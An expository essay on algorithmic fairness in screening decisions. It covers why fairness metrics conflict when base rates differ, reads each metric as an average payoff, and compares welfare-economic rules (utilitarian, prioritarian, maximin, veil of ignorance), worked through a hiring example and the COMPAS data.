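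The error rates differ because the base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reports that 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, and shows that error rates must then be unequal if a high score implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups. She also considers the harm these errors can do. If a medium or high score adds 12 months to a sentence, the average sentence of defendants who do not reoffend is about 2.6 months longer for Black defendants than for white defendants, which is 12 months multiplied by the gap in their error rates. Adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge reduces the difference in errors, but among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a medium or high score were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

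The data are also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a processing error that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36% to 45%. This changed the precision figures but had little effect on the error rates. Chouldechova points to a deeper problem. The records show arrests, and US police solve only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, every metric that relies on knowing who reoffended could mislead.

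Hiring data have the same weakness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports that Sariola and colleagues (2026) resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates were equal, and the usual metrics then appeared to show parity. Data from an audit study, in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's group, still showed a gap of about 10%. Of the metrics listed, only admission rates require no judgement about who was really suitable.

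### Why the metrics conflict

Let p be a group's base rate, and write TPR and FPR for its true and false positive rates. The gate rightly admits a share p × TPR of the group and wrongly admits a share (1 − p) × FPR. The ratio of rightful to wrongful admissions is therefore

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR.

For group A the right-hand side is 1 × 4 = 4, so there are four suitable hires for every unsuitable one and precision is 80%. For group B it is 3/7 × 4 = 12/7, so precision is 63%. When two groups have different base rates but the same error rates, their precision has to differ. If their precision is the same instead, as it nearly was for COMPAS, at least one of the error rates has to differ.

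Chouldechova derives the same identity in a slightly different form and lists three options. The evaluator can let the true positive rates, the false positive rates, or precision differ between groups. Suppose the company wants equal precision and judges group B at the strict setting. If that setting's usual true and false positive rates of 60% and 8% also hold within group B, the company admits 90 suitable and 28 unsuitable people from it. Group B's precision rises from 63% to 76%, close to group A's 80%, but a suitable person in group B has a 60% chance of a job, compared with 80% for a suitable person in group A.

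If a high COMPAS score had to indicate the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants, and non-reoffenders in both groups had to be equally likely to get one, about 70% of Black reoffenders would have had to get a low score. Chouldechova therefore suggests that, at least in some cases, it is best to equalise the error rates and let precision differ, if necessary by using a different cutoff for each group.

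The identity does allow equal precision and equal error rates when a gate admits nobody unsuitable. If it admits half of the suitable people in each group, for example, precision is 100% in both groups and the error rates are equal, whatever the base rates. But a third of the people rejected from group A are suitable, compared with only 18% of those rejected from group B, so a rejection means something different in each group.

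*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a result without this loophole. It considers software that gives each person a probability of being suitable, and it sets three conditions. The scores must be calibrated within each group, suitable people must have the same average score in both groups, and so must unsuitable people. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the software predicts perfectly.

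The proof takes a few lines. Call the average score of unsuitable people x and the average score of suitable people y. These are the same in both groups by assumption. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of suitable people in it, so

- in group A, 250x + 250y = 250,
- in group B, 350x + 150y = 150.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. Every unsuitable person scores 0 and every suitable person scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had equal base rates, the two equations would have the same solutions, and many other pairs of x and y would work. Even software that gives everyone the base rate as their score would then meet all three conditions.

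The theorem doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of human interviewers faces the same limit. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can all approximately hold only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Equal admission rates conflict with equal error rates for a similar reason. When the error rates are equal, the gap in admission rates is the gap in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which here is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if suitable and unsuitable people are equally likely to be admitted. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) proves this and shows that the conflict is greater when the classifier is more accurate. For example, a perfect screener would admit 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage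 points.

Researchers have since proposed many more criteria, but *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair. A model can still be partially fair, but it loses more predictive power the more the groups' base rates differ. All these results take the base rates as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) questions that assumption, since people may change what they do when they know how a classifier will treat them.

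### Each metric as an average payoff

An evaluator who can't satisfy every fairness metric has to choose among them, and their names give little guidance. In *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023) show that each metric is the average payoff to the subjects in a group, given a particular payoff table and a particular condition on whose payoffs count. They call this condition the "claim differentiator" because it separates people with different moral claims to the benefit.

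| | Rightly admitted | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly rejected | Rightly rejected | Whose payoffs count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission rate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Everyone's |
| True positive rate | 1 | – | 0 | – | Suitable people's |
| False positive rate | – | 1 | – | 0 | Unsuitable people's |
| Precision | 1 | 0 | – | – | Admitted people's |

A dash marks a payoff that has no effect on the metric.

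The first row is the applicants' original table, in which any job is worth +1. Group A's average is (200 + 50)/500 = 0.50 and group B's is (120 + 70)/500 = 0.38, which are also their admission rates. More generally, if admission is worth a and rejection is worth r, a group's average payoff is r + (a − r) × its admission rate. As long as a and r differ and are the same for everyone, the groups' averages are equal only if their admission rates are equal.

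This leaves out any harm that admission does. If a wrongful admission counts as −1 for the applicant, the averages become 0.30 and 0.10, so group B is further behind than its admission rate suggests. Admitting more of its members could leave the group worse off. In an example from Baumann and colleagues, a cancer drug cures everyone who takes it but gives some patients severe side effects. Measured in years of healthy life, a patient cured without side effects loses nothing, an untreated patient loses 0.4 and a patient cured with side effects loses 0.8. The drug is therefore worth taking for patients with at least a 50% chance of avoiding side effects, and the hospital treats exactly these patients. If side effects are more common in a minority group, fewer of its members get the drug. To raise their treatment rate, the hospital would have to treat patients with, for example, a 40% chance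 of avoiding side effects, who lose 0.48 on average with the drug and 0.4 without it.

For the true positive rate, the payoffs can stay the same and only the condition changes, as Wilms and Heitz also point out. Among the 250 suitable people in group A, 200 receive 1 and 50 receive 0, for an average of 0.8. In group B, 120 of the 150 suitable people receive 1, so the average is also 0.8. The calculation no longer includes the 600 unsuitable applicants, so the company could hire all the unsuitable people in group B and none of those in group A without changing the result.

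According to Baumann and colleagues, a bank that demands equal true positive rates for men and women assumes that a loan is worth the same to every borrower who would repay, that only these borrowers have a claim to one, and that what happens to the others doesn't matter. All three assumptions are open to dispute. For example, someone who can't repay may still benefit from the money, or may end up much worse off.

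The table for precision gives 1 to admitted people who are suitable and 0 to admitted people who aren't. If any job is worth +1 to the applicant, everyone admitted has the same payoff, and a gap in precision makes no difference to them. If a wrongful admission is instead worth −1 to the applicant, the average payoff of an admitted person is 2 × precision − 1, which is 0.60 in group A and 0.26 in group B. Equal precision therefore matters to the applicants themselves only if getting in by mistake has different consequences from getting in on merit. Precision also leaves out everyone who is turned away. The company could hire five people from group B, four of them suitable, and match group A's precision of 80% while rejecting the other 146 suitable people in group B.

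All the standard metrics also require equality between groups. Baumann and colleagues describe other standards, such as doing as well as possible for the worse-off group or guaranteeing each group a minimum. The standard metrics leave out the evaluator's payoff. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) include it in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* and ask how far to pursue fairness when it conflicts with that payoff.

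Group averages can also hide errors, just as totals can. Suppose the 150 suitable people in group B are 75 men and 75 women, and the company hires 120 of them, including all the men but only 45 of the women. The group's true positive rate is still 80%, but it is 100% for the men and 60% for the women. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this problem and respond by comparing groups only where membership is plausibly a cause of the inequality. Evaluators can use narrower groups, but judging what each group is owed gets harder as the number of groups grows.

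### When people gain from mistakes

If a metric is meant to protect the people under judgement, it should bear some relation to how well off they are. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, find that in general it doesn't. They start with one person's preferences over errors:

| | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 0 | λ |
| Unsuitable | γ | 0 |

Here λ is what a wrongful rejection is worth to a suitable person, compared with getting in, and γ is what a wrongful admission is worth to an unsuitable person, compared with being rejected. Any payoff table can take this form after the same harmless shift in its entries that Ling and Sheng use for costs. A person whose chance of being suitable is p then has an expected payoff of

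p × λ × (1 − TPR) + (1 − p) × γ × FPR.

Suppose λ and γ are the same size. If both are −1, the expected payoff is minus the probability of a mistake, so it rises with accuracy. If both are +1, the payoff falls as accuracy rises. Patty and Penn mention military conflict, where one side may want the other to misread it, though such a preference seems odd for a job applicant. If one is positive and the other negative, the payoff depends on which mistakes the gate makes, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the person is better or worse off.

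Job applicants can easily be in this last position. If any job is worth +1 to them, λ is −1 and γ is +1. If a wrongful admission costs them 1, both are −1. Their totals at the three settings are:

| | Strict | Standard | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.2% | 80% | 71% |
| Total if a wrongful admission costs 1 (λ = −1, γ = −1) | −208 | −200 | −290 |
| Total if any job is worth +1 (λ = −1, γ = +1) | −112 | 40 | 250 |

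Each total is 400 lower than in the applicants' earlier tables, because the 400 suitable people now score 0 when they are admitted. When a wrongful admission does harm, the settings rank in the same order as their accuracy. When applicants welcome any job, moving from the standard to the loose setting lowers accuracy by 9 percentage points but raises the applicants' total by 210.

### Envy before the decision and prejudice after it

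Patty and Penn then look for conditions under which fairness metrics do match what people want. In their model, people choose whether to become suitable, for instance by training for the job. Each person has a private characteristic, such as how hard the training is for them. A rule is envy-free if, before the decision, nobody who knows the rule and their own characteristic would rather belong to the other group.

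With two decisions, two kinds of behaviour and preferences that don't depend on group membership, they prove that a rule is envy-free if and only if its error rates are equal across groups. If the error rates are equal, suitable people have the same chance of getting the job in either group, and so do unsuitable people, so nobody would gain by switching groups. If the error rates differ, someone who wants the job would have a better chance in the other group.

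The result depends on its assumptions. If everyone in group A wanted the job and nobody in group B did, hiring all of group A and none of group B would cause no envy, though the error rates would be as unequal as possible. An appendix shows that the result can also fail if people are indifferent to one of the errors. With three or more possible decisions, equal error rates still guarantee that nobody is envious, but a rule can be envy-free without them. The model also assumes that one person's payoff doesn't depend on what others do, which is doubtful when applicants compete for a few posts.

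At the standard setting, applicants in group B have nothing to envy in this sense. But this definition assumes that people keep their own characteristics when they imagine switching groups. Someone who didn't yet know whether they would become suitable might well rather be born into group A, where 50% of applicants get in, than into group B, where 38% do. Patty and Penn set this wider comparison aside because it is often impossible to satisfy when the groups' characteristics differ. Equal error rates do not address whatever made fewer people in group B suitable.

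Their second idea, "prejudice freeness", applies after the decision. It requires that nobody who has received a given decision would rather have received it as a member of the other group. Patty and Penn assume that people benefit when others think they are suitable. An employer, judge or loan officer who sees the decision and the person's group will use both to judge how likely the person is to be suitable. At the standard setting, such an observer should think that a person admitted from group B is 63% likely to be suitable, compared with 80% for group A. For rejected people, the figures are 10% for group B and 20% for group A, so members of group B would do better in group A whichever decision they received.

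If there are two possible decisions and a good reputation is worth the same in both groups, prejudice freeness is equivalent to equal precision. Patty and Penn define equal precision more strictly than Chouldechova does, because they require both rejection and admission to carry the same information in each group. Together, the two equivalences and the impossibility results imply that a rule generally can't be both envy-free and prejudice-free when base rates differ. An employer then usually can't give applicants from both groups the same chances before the decision and also the same standing after it.

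Patty and Penn also describe a plainly discriminatory rule that makes no mistakes about the people it discriminates against. Suppose a company rejects everyone in one group whatever they do, and judges the other group on an imperfect test. Nobody in the rejected group has any reason to train for the job, so if none of them enjoys training for its own sake, none will be suitable. Every rejection in that group is then correct, while some decisions about the favoured group are wrong. An auditor who looked only at mistakes would think the company treated the rejected group better. Comparing admission rates, which are calculated without regard to who is suitable, would reveal the discrimination.

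## Welfare economics: weights set by adding up everyone's gains and losses

A company could give suitable applicants in both groups the same chance of a job and still hire so few people that its customers wait an hour for service. Fairness metrics wouldn't reveal this problem, because they only compare applicants with one another. Cost-sensitive learning would count the delay only if it cost the company money. Welfare economics ranks policies by how well off people are under them, so it counts the customers' loss even if the delay costs the company nothing.

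The argument for this approach is that a screening rule is a policy, like a speed limit. It applies to many people, helps some and harms others, and somebody could have set it differently. Few people would choose a speed limit by looking only at drivers' journey times, since cars also hit pedestrians. Similarly, a bad hire, a missed job and a bungled repair all matter because they make someone worse off. Owning the screening software doesn't make the employer's losses more important than anyone else's. An evaluator that counts only its own payoffs gives everyone else a weight of zero, which needs as much justification as any other weight.

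### One total for all three parties

Economists often imagine a social planner, a real or fictitious decision maker who acts on society's preferences. The planner uses a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's gains and losses into one ranking of outcomes. Adler and Norheim, in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, trace the concept to a 1938 article by the economist Abram Bergson. The simplest such function adds the payoffs up:

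| | Strict | Standard | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | **144** | 80 | −160 |
| Applicants | 288 | 440 | **650** |
| Customers | 432 | **520** | 490 |
| Sum | 864 | **1,040** | 980 |
| Sum with applicants counted twice | 1,152 | 1,480 | **1,630** |

With equal weights, the standard setting has the best total. The employer would choose the strict setting, which is 64 better for the employer and 240 worse for everyone else.

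The planner's threshold is found by adding the parties' payoff tables cell by cell. A rightful admission is worth 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and a wrongful one is worth −2 + 1 − 1 = −2, so G is 4, L is 2 and the threshold is 2/(4 + 2) = 1/3. If applicants count twice, the two values become 5 and −1 and the threshold falls to 1/6. In general, if applicants have weight a, the threshold is (3 − a)/6. Among the three settings, the loose one is better than the standard one once a is above about 1.29, and at a weight of 3 the planner would admit everyone.

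A planner might give applicants extra weight because many of them are poor. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, multiply each person's utility by a weight the planner chooses and define welfare as the average of the results. They point out that equal weights are also a choice. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, also arrived at a weighted sum. He argued that whether the weights are objective or value judgements depends on how much factual information is available.

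The weight on applicants sometimes makes no difference. If an applicant loses 1 from a wrongful admission, the three sums are 768, 800 and 440, and counting applicants twice changes them to 960, 1,000 and 550. Standard has the highest sum both times, and the threshold is 1/2 whatever the weight. In this example, the planner has to choose a weight only if applicants gain from wrongful admission.

No move between settings is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, because each move lowers some party's total. With a side payment, the move from the strict to the standard setting could be one. If the payoffs are amounts of money and customers pay the employer 70 through higher prices, the standard setting gives the employer 150, the applicants 440 and the customers 450, all more than under the strict setting. Without the payment, the planner has to decide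 whether the gains to applicants and customers justify the employer's loss.

### Effects on third parties

In the running example, leaving out the customers wouldn't change the planner's choice. Their payoffs of +2 and −1 happen to equal the sum of the employer's and the applicants' payoffs, so the total ranks the settings in the same order with or without them.

That is a coincidence of the numbers. Suppose instead that the job is driving a bus and an unsuitable driver means a loss of 6 for passengers, because some of those drivers crash. The passengers' totals are 192, −80 and −860, and the three-party sums are 624, 440 and −370. The planner's threshold rises to 7/11, or about 64%, and strict is now the best setting. A planner who counted only the bus company and the applicants would still choose standard, which is worse for the passengers.

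Ignoring someone's losses can also distort decisions other than the threshold. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that deters dishonesty by checking some applicants and penalising those it flags, who are sometimes honest. The firm and the planner agree on how much deterrence to aim for, but a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks. The planner prefers more checks and milder penalties, because the harm to someone wrongly accused grows faster than the penalty.

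### What adding payoffs assumes

Adding the parties' payoffs treats their separate units as equal. Multiplying every payoff in one party's table by 10 wouldn't change that party's own threshold, but it would give that party ten times the weight in the sum.

The exchange rate doesn't have to be exact, though. If one employer point is worth k applicant or customer points, standard has the highest sum for any k between 0.75 and 3.75. Strict has the highest sum above that range, and loose does below it. So a planner who is confident only that the points are worth roughly the same can still choose standard.

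Some economists have rejected even rough comparisons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow, whose 1951 book founded the field of social choice, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. His framework uses only each person's ranking of the options, so the planner knows that the employer prefers strict and the customers prefer standard, but can't compare the employer's loss of 64 with the others' gain of 240. According to Adler and Norheim, Amartya Sen extended the framework in 1970 by letting the social ranking depend on well-being numbers, which made it possible again to use rules such as adding up everyone's well-being.

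It would be hard to run any public policy without comparing different people's gains and losses. People make these comparisons all the time, for example when they give up a seat to someone on crutches. But the comparisons depend on what counts as being better off. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) stresses that values determine what social welfare is. A planner who measures only income will value a dull, well-paid job more highly than a planner who measures satisfaction will.

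### Utilitarian, prioritarian and maximin rules

Adding up is only one possible welfare function. Write w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for the well-being of each of n people. Three standard rules are:

- **Utilitarian:** W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- **Prioritarian:** W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ), where g always rises but flattens out as w grows
- **Maximin:** W = the smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ

Because g flattens out, the prioritarian rule gives more weight to benefits to people who are worse off. A common choice is g(w) = w^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or log w when γ = 1, where γ sets how much priority the worse off receive. The rule is utilitarian at γ = 0 and approaches maximin as γ grows without limit.

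Adler and Norheim illustrate the difference with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, to which Derek Parfit later added numbers. A family with one healthy child and one ill child must choose between the city, which has better treatment, and a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the ill child's 10 and 9. The rules give these scores:

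| | City | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 30 | **34** |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1/2 | 15.3 | **16** |
| Prioritarian, γ = 2 | **−0.150** | −0.151 |
| Maximin | **10** | 9 |

Where the family should live depends on how much priority the worse off get. Moderate priority still favours the suburb, because the healthy child would gain five times as much there as the ill child would lose. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) lets the degree of priority vary with the overall level of welfare, so a hospital could be more utilitarian in an emergency than in normal times.

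If any job is worth +1, maximin applied to the applicants alone ranks the three settings equally, because the worst-off applicants at each are rejected and get 0. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off people, and so on upwards. It ranks loose first, because only 350 people get nothing there. If a wrongly admitted applicant instead loses 1, leximin ranks strict first, because only 48 people suffer that loss. With that loss, a planner who followed maximin and could choose any threshold would hire nobody unless the software could identify someone certain to be suitable, because one likely failure would outweigh any number of successful careers.

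Payoff tables record how much a decision changes someone's position, but maximin and prioritarian rules also depend on how well off the person was beforehand. The model in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen, Hooker and Leben, 2024) includes both the baseline level, where a rejected person stays, and the amount a selected person gains on top of it. With a fixed number of places, the planner selects the people whose selection raises W the most. Suppose there is one post, which would raise a comfortable applicant from level 4 to 5.5 and a poor applicant from level 1 to 2. A utilitarian planner hires the comfortable applicant, who gains more. If g is the square root of well-being, hiring the comfortable applicant adds 0.35 to W and hiring the poor one adds 0.41, so a prioritarian planner hires the poor applicant.

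Chen and colleagues then ask when this rule produces the equalities that fairness metrics require. It gives equal admission rates only at a particular degree of priority, if at all, and it rarely supports equal precision. In one of their scenarios, selection harms a third of the disadvantaged group, as when borrowers lose their homes after failing to repay a mortgage. The planner then never selects more than two thirds of that group, however strong the priority. Requiring equal admission rates sets no such limit, because the requirement doesn't depend on whether admission helps. The scenarios use invented, evenly spread benefits, so the exact proportions shouldn't be applied to real lenders.

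### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

To prevent people from favouring themselves when choosing fair rules, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a "veil of ignorance". People would choose principles for their society without knowing anything about their own personal characteristics or social circumstances (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Rawls argued that they would allow inequalities only if these brought the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

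Harsanyi had used a similar device earlier and reached a different conclusion. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, credit his 1953 paper with a first sketch of the Impartial Observer Theorem. An observer who has an equal chance of being anyone, and who follows the standard theory of choice under risk, maximises expected utility, which in this case is the average utility of everyone in society. Unlike Rawls's choosers, who guard against the worst position, this observer will accept a small chance of it for a higher average.

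Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, apply the idea to automated decisions. The designer of a model imagines being one of the people it will judge, without knowing which one. In their test on the COMPAS data, a person's benefit depends on the outcome:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 1 | 1.5 |
| Rejected | 0 | 1 |

The benefit measures how a person's treatment compares with what they deserve. It is 1 for someone who gets the right decision, less than 1 for someone treated too harshly and more than 1 for someone treated too leniently. Heidari and colleagues convert a benefit b into utility by raising it to a power between 0 and 1, which makes the chooser averse to risk. Their welfare measure is the average utility of everyone being judged.

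If utility is the square root of benefit, two gates with the same average benefit of 1 can have different average utilities. The first gate gives everyone exactly 1, so average utility is 1. The second gives half the people 0.5 and the other half 1.5, so average utility is (0.71 + 1.22)/2 ≈ 0.97. Someone behind the veil sees the second gate as a coin toss, while an observer who looks at the results afterwards sees an unequal distribution. The chance of landing in each position equals the share of people who end up there, so the same calculation penalises both risk and inequality.

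Heidari and colleagues prove that their welfare measure ranks two models in the same order as the Atkinson index, a standard measure of inequality, when both models give the same average benefit. The rankings can differ when the averages differ. In one of their examples, the first model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and the second gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first model is better by a measure of inequality, but the welfare measure ranks the second higher. Under the second model, one person gets 0.02 less and the other four get at least 0.1 more each.

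It is unclear whether this aversion to inequality is a moral principle or a fact about people's tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* draws this distinction for income. If each extra pound adds less to a person's utility, a purely utilitarian planner will prefer equal incomes without caring about equality of utility. Heidari and colleagues' measure can be read either way. It is utilitarian if the square root describes how much people enjoy a benefit, and prioritarian if the benefit is itself their well-being and the square root represents the planner's greater concern for people with less of it.

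For the 1,000 applicants, their benefit table gives:

| | Strict | Standard | Loose | Admit everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benefit | 0.864 | 0.980 | 1.115 | **1.300** |
| Average utility (square root) | 0.851 | 0.947 | 1.041 | **1.135** |

Admitting everyone is best for the subjects, and Heidari and colleagues show that this holds in general. They therefore look for the most accurate model that keeps average utility above a chosen floor, rather than maximising welfare. With a floor of 0.9, the company could use the standard setting, which is 80% accurate, but a floor of 1 would leave only the loose setting, which is 71% accurate. On the COMPAS data, raising the floor narrowed the gaps in error rates between racial groups and reduced accuracy. The gap in wrongful rejections disappeared only when the model stopped wrongly rejecting anyone.

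I have two reservations about this table that concern its content and not its mathematics.

Heidari and colleagues' measure gives a defendant who is rightly kept in jail the same benefit as one who is rightly released, although the first has lost his or her freedom. It also leaves out everyone except the subjects, a limit Heidari and colleagues acknowledge when they compare it with an earlier proposal that counts crimes prevented and the cost of detention. Releasing a high-risk defendant may benefit the defendant but harm the public, and their measure counts only the effect on the defendant.

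The maximin formula also simplifies Rawls. Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that Rawls puts basic liberties and fair access to positions ahead of helping the least advantaged. Rawls also applied his principle to primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than to utility. Rigobon tested how much average performance a designer must give up to protect the worst-off individual. With simple models, reducing the largest individual loss raised the average loss on two of five datasets, including COMPAS, while on the other three the largest loss barely changed. On COMPAS, larger neural networks could reduce the largest loss while keeping the average loss about the same, so part of the trade-off came from using simple models.

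### Accuracy as a welfare function

A developer who trains a model only for accuracy still makes all these choices, because accuracy has a built-in payoff table. Rosenfeld and Xu add that accuracy is also a welfare function, because it averages over people and gives each the same weight. In hiring, it gives an unsuitable applicant's rejection the same value as a suitable applicant's job.

They give the example of a school that uses a model to choose which students receive extra help before a final exam. The most accurate model best predicts whether the help will work, but its accuracy doesn't depend on how much each student would gain from passing, so a student who needs the certificate to get a job counts the same as one who can join the family business.

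Two equally accurate classifiers can also produce different total welfare. In an example from *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026), a third of cases are equally likely to belong to either of two classes, so how the classifier labels them doesn't affect its accuracy. But if a correct label is worth 3 to members of the first class and 1 to members of the second, putting all the uncertain cases in the first class yields an average of 1.5 per uncertain case, compared with 0.5 for putting them all in the second.

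Weighting each person's prediction by its value resembles cost-sensitive learning in which every case has its own error penalty. An important difference, according to Rosenfeld and Xu, is that people know their own values and the planner doesn't. If a higher value brings better treatment, people have a reason to exaggerate.

### When the evaluator and society want different people

So far, the parties have disagreed about payoffs but agreed on who is suitable. Laufer, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Evaluation*, drop that assumption. In their model, society wants to find people with some property and leaves the testing to an evaluator, who has aims of its own. They describe a person's situation in full detail as a "state", and define four sets of states:

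- Iₛ, the states that society wants to find
- Iₑ, the states that the evaluator wants to find
- P, the states that pass the test
- R, the states that the subject can reach with the effort he or she can afford

Any state is either in or out of each set, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 cases. Laufer and colleagues illustrate eight of them, leaving R aside, with a deliberately exaggerated law firm that wants staff from wealthy families and looks for them by inviting candidates to play golf. Society wants competent lawyers. The same result then gets a different name depending on whose definition of "suitable" applies:

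| Candidate and result | By society's definition | By the firm's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Strong record, grew up with golf, passes | Rightly admitted | Rightly admitted |
| Strong record, grew up with golf, is ill on the day and fails | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly rejected |
| Strong record, learned golf at law school, passes | Rightly admitted | **Wrongly admitted** |
| Strong record, no golf, fails | Wrongly rejected | **Rightly rejected** |
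| Weak record, grew up with golf, passes | Wrongly admitted | **Rightly admitted** |
| Weak record, grew up with golf, fails because of a drug test | Rightly rejected | **Wrongly rejected** |
| Weak record, no golf, lies about experience and passes | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly admitted |
| Weak record, no golf, fails | Rightly rejected | Rightly rejected |

In the third row, the firm would say that the candidate gamed its test. Laufer and colleagues think her golf lessons may be justified, because they help a competent lawyer past an unfair barrier. R matters here too, because if her law school offered no lessons and she couldn't afford any, she couldn't reach any passing state.

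The disagreement also affects the sums. Suppose that, by the customers' definition, 60 of the 320 people whom the company rightly admits at the standard setting are incompetent but fit in socially, while 40 of the 120 it wrongly admits are competent but don't fit in. The customers then get 300 good staff and 140 bad ones, for a total of 460 instead of 520. A planner who used the company's confusion matrix for everyone would overstate the benefit to customers by 60.

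Grade inflation shows that a test can please both the evaluator and the people it evaluates while failing society. Laufer and colleagues cite a study of 200 US colleges and universities in which the share of A grades rose from 15% in 1960 to 43% in 2009. Students like high grades, instructors who give them get better evaluations, and colleges benefit from successful graduates and grateful donors. An analysis of only the college and its students might find nothing wrong, but employers and others who rely on grades can no longer tell as easily who excelled. Laufer and colleagues note that scholars still dispute how much harm this does.

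By this standard, a good test passes everyone who has the property society wants, and no one else. If the wrong people pass by the evaluator's own criteria, that suggests an imperfect test, while a difference between the evaluator's criteria and society's suggests that the evaluator's aims are biased. Outsiders can have trouble telling these problems apart, and an evaluator may blame measurement error for results it intended.

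The four sets record only whether a state belongs to each, so they don't show how bad each mismatch is. When mistakes are unavoidable, the planner still needs payoffs to decide which ones to risk. As Laufer and colleagues acknowledge, "society" is also a simplification, because its members disagree about what a test should measure.

### Harm to some people for the benefit of others

A common objection to adding up payoffs is that it allows a planner to sacrifice some people for others. Suppose again that a wrongful admission lowers an applicant's payoff by 1. Moving from strict to standard screening raises the three-party sum from 768 to 800, because 80 other people get jobs and customers get better service, but it also admits 72 more people who fail at the job and end up worse off. A utilitarian planner accepts this no matter how badly off those 72 people were to start with.

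Prioritarians reply that the planner should add up the payoffs only after giving more weight to people at lower levels. Suppose all applicants start at level 2, rise to 3 if they succeed in the job and fall to 1 if they fail, and let g be the square root. Each success adds 0.32 and each failure subtracts 0.41. Counting only the applicants, the gains over hiring nobody are:

| | Strict | Standard | Loose |
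|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 192 | **200** | 110 |
| Prioritarian, everyone starts at 2 | **56.4** | 52.0 | 8.9 |
| Prioritarian, everyone starts at 10 | 29.3 | **29.9** | 14.8 |

The prioritarian planner protects the 72 if applicants start out poor, but not if they start out comfortable, so the reply works only if the planner knows roughly how well off people are. It also solves the problem only partly. Rigobon points out that under a rule of this kind, a large enough benefit to others can justify any harm to the worst-off. When everyone starts at 2, for example, two successful hires still outweigh one failure.

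If applicants know only the base rate before the decision, and the payoffs fully capture how they value risky prospects, all 1,000 narrowly prefer the standard setting to the strict one. The prioritarian planner in the second row still chooses strict. This violates the ex ante Pareto principle, which requires the planner to prefer a policy that gives everyone better prospects.

The planner could avoid the conflict by applying g to each person's expected well-being instead of to the final result. But Adler and Norheim explain that any prioritarian rule that satisfies ex ante Pareto must violate Dominance, another plausible principle, under which a policy is better if its outcome is better in every possible situation. Utilitarianism satisfies both. Prioritarians can answer that violating ex ante Pareto is acceptable if it allows a rule to take account of who bears the losses.

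Other critics think that prioritarians give weight to the wrong thing. Roger Crisp argues that priority should stop above some threshold, since it hardly matters whether a benefit goes to a rich person or a very rich one. People who believe in rights may say that an applicant is entitled to an honest assessment even if a dishonest one would produce a higher total. Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin object that it is unfair in itself for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. A prioritarian sum leaves out this unfairness because each person's contribution depends only on their own level of well-being. If groups A and B start out equally well off, the same mistakes therefore give the same total however they are split between the groups, as they do in a plain sum.

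## Can equality between groups justify a worse result for everyone?

At the standard setting, the company admits 250 of the 500 applicants in group A and 190 of the 500 in group B. It can equalise the admission rates by admitting 60 more people from B, which brings both rates to 50%, or by rejecting 60 more from A, which brings both to 38%. Suppose it takes the highest-scoring people it had rejected from B, of whom 15 are suitable, or drops the lowest-scoring people it had admitted from A, of whom 36 are suitable. If any job is worth +1 to an applicant, the totals change like this:

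| | Admit 60 more from B | Reject 60 more from A |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants in group A | 0 | −60 |
| Applicants in group B | +60 | 0 |
| Employer | −75 | +12 |
| Customers | −15 | −48 |
| Sum | −30 | −96 |

The gap in admission rates is zero after either change, so the metric doesn't distinguish between them. Group B gets 60 more jobs from the first change and none from the second. An employer that has to close the gap and counts only its own payoffs will choose the second.

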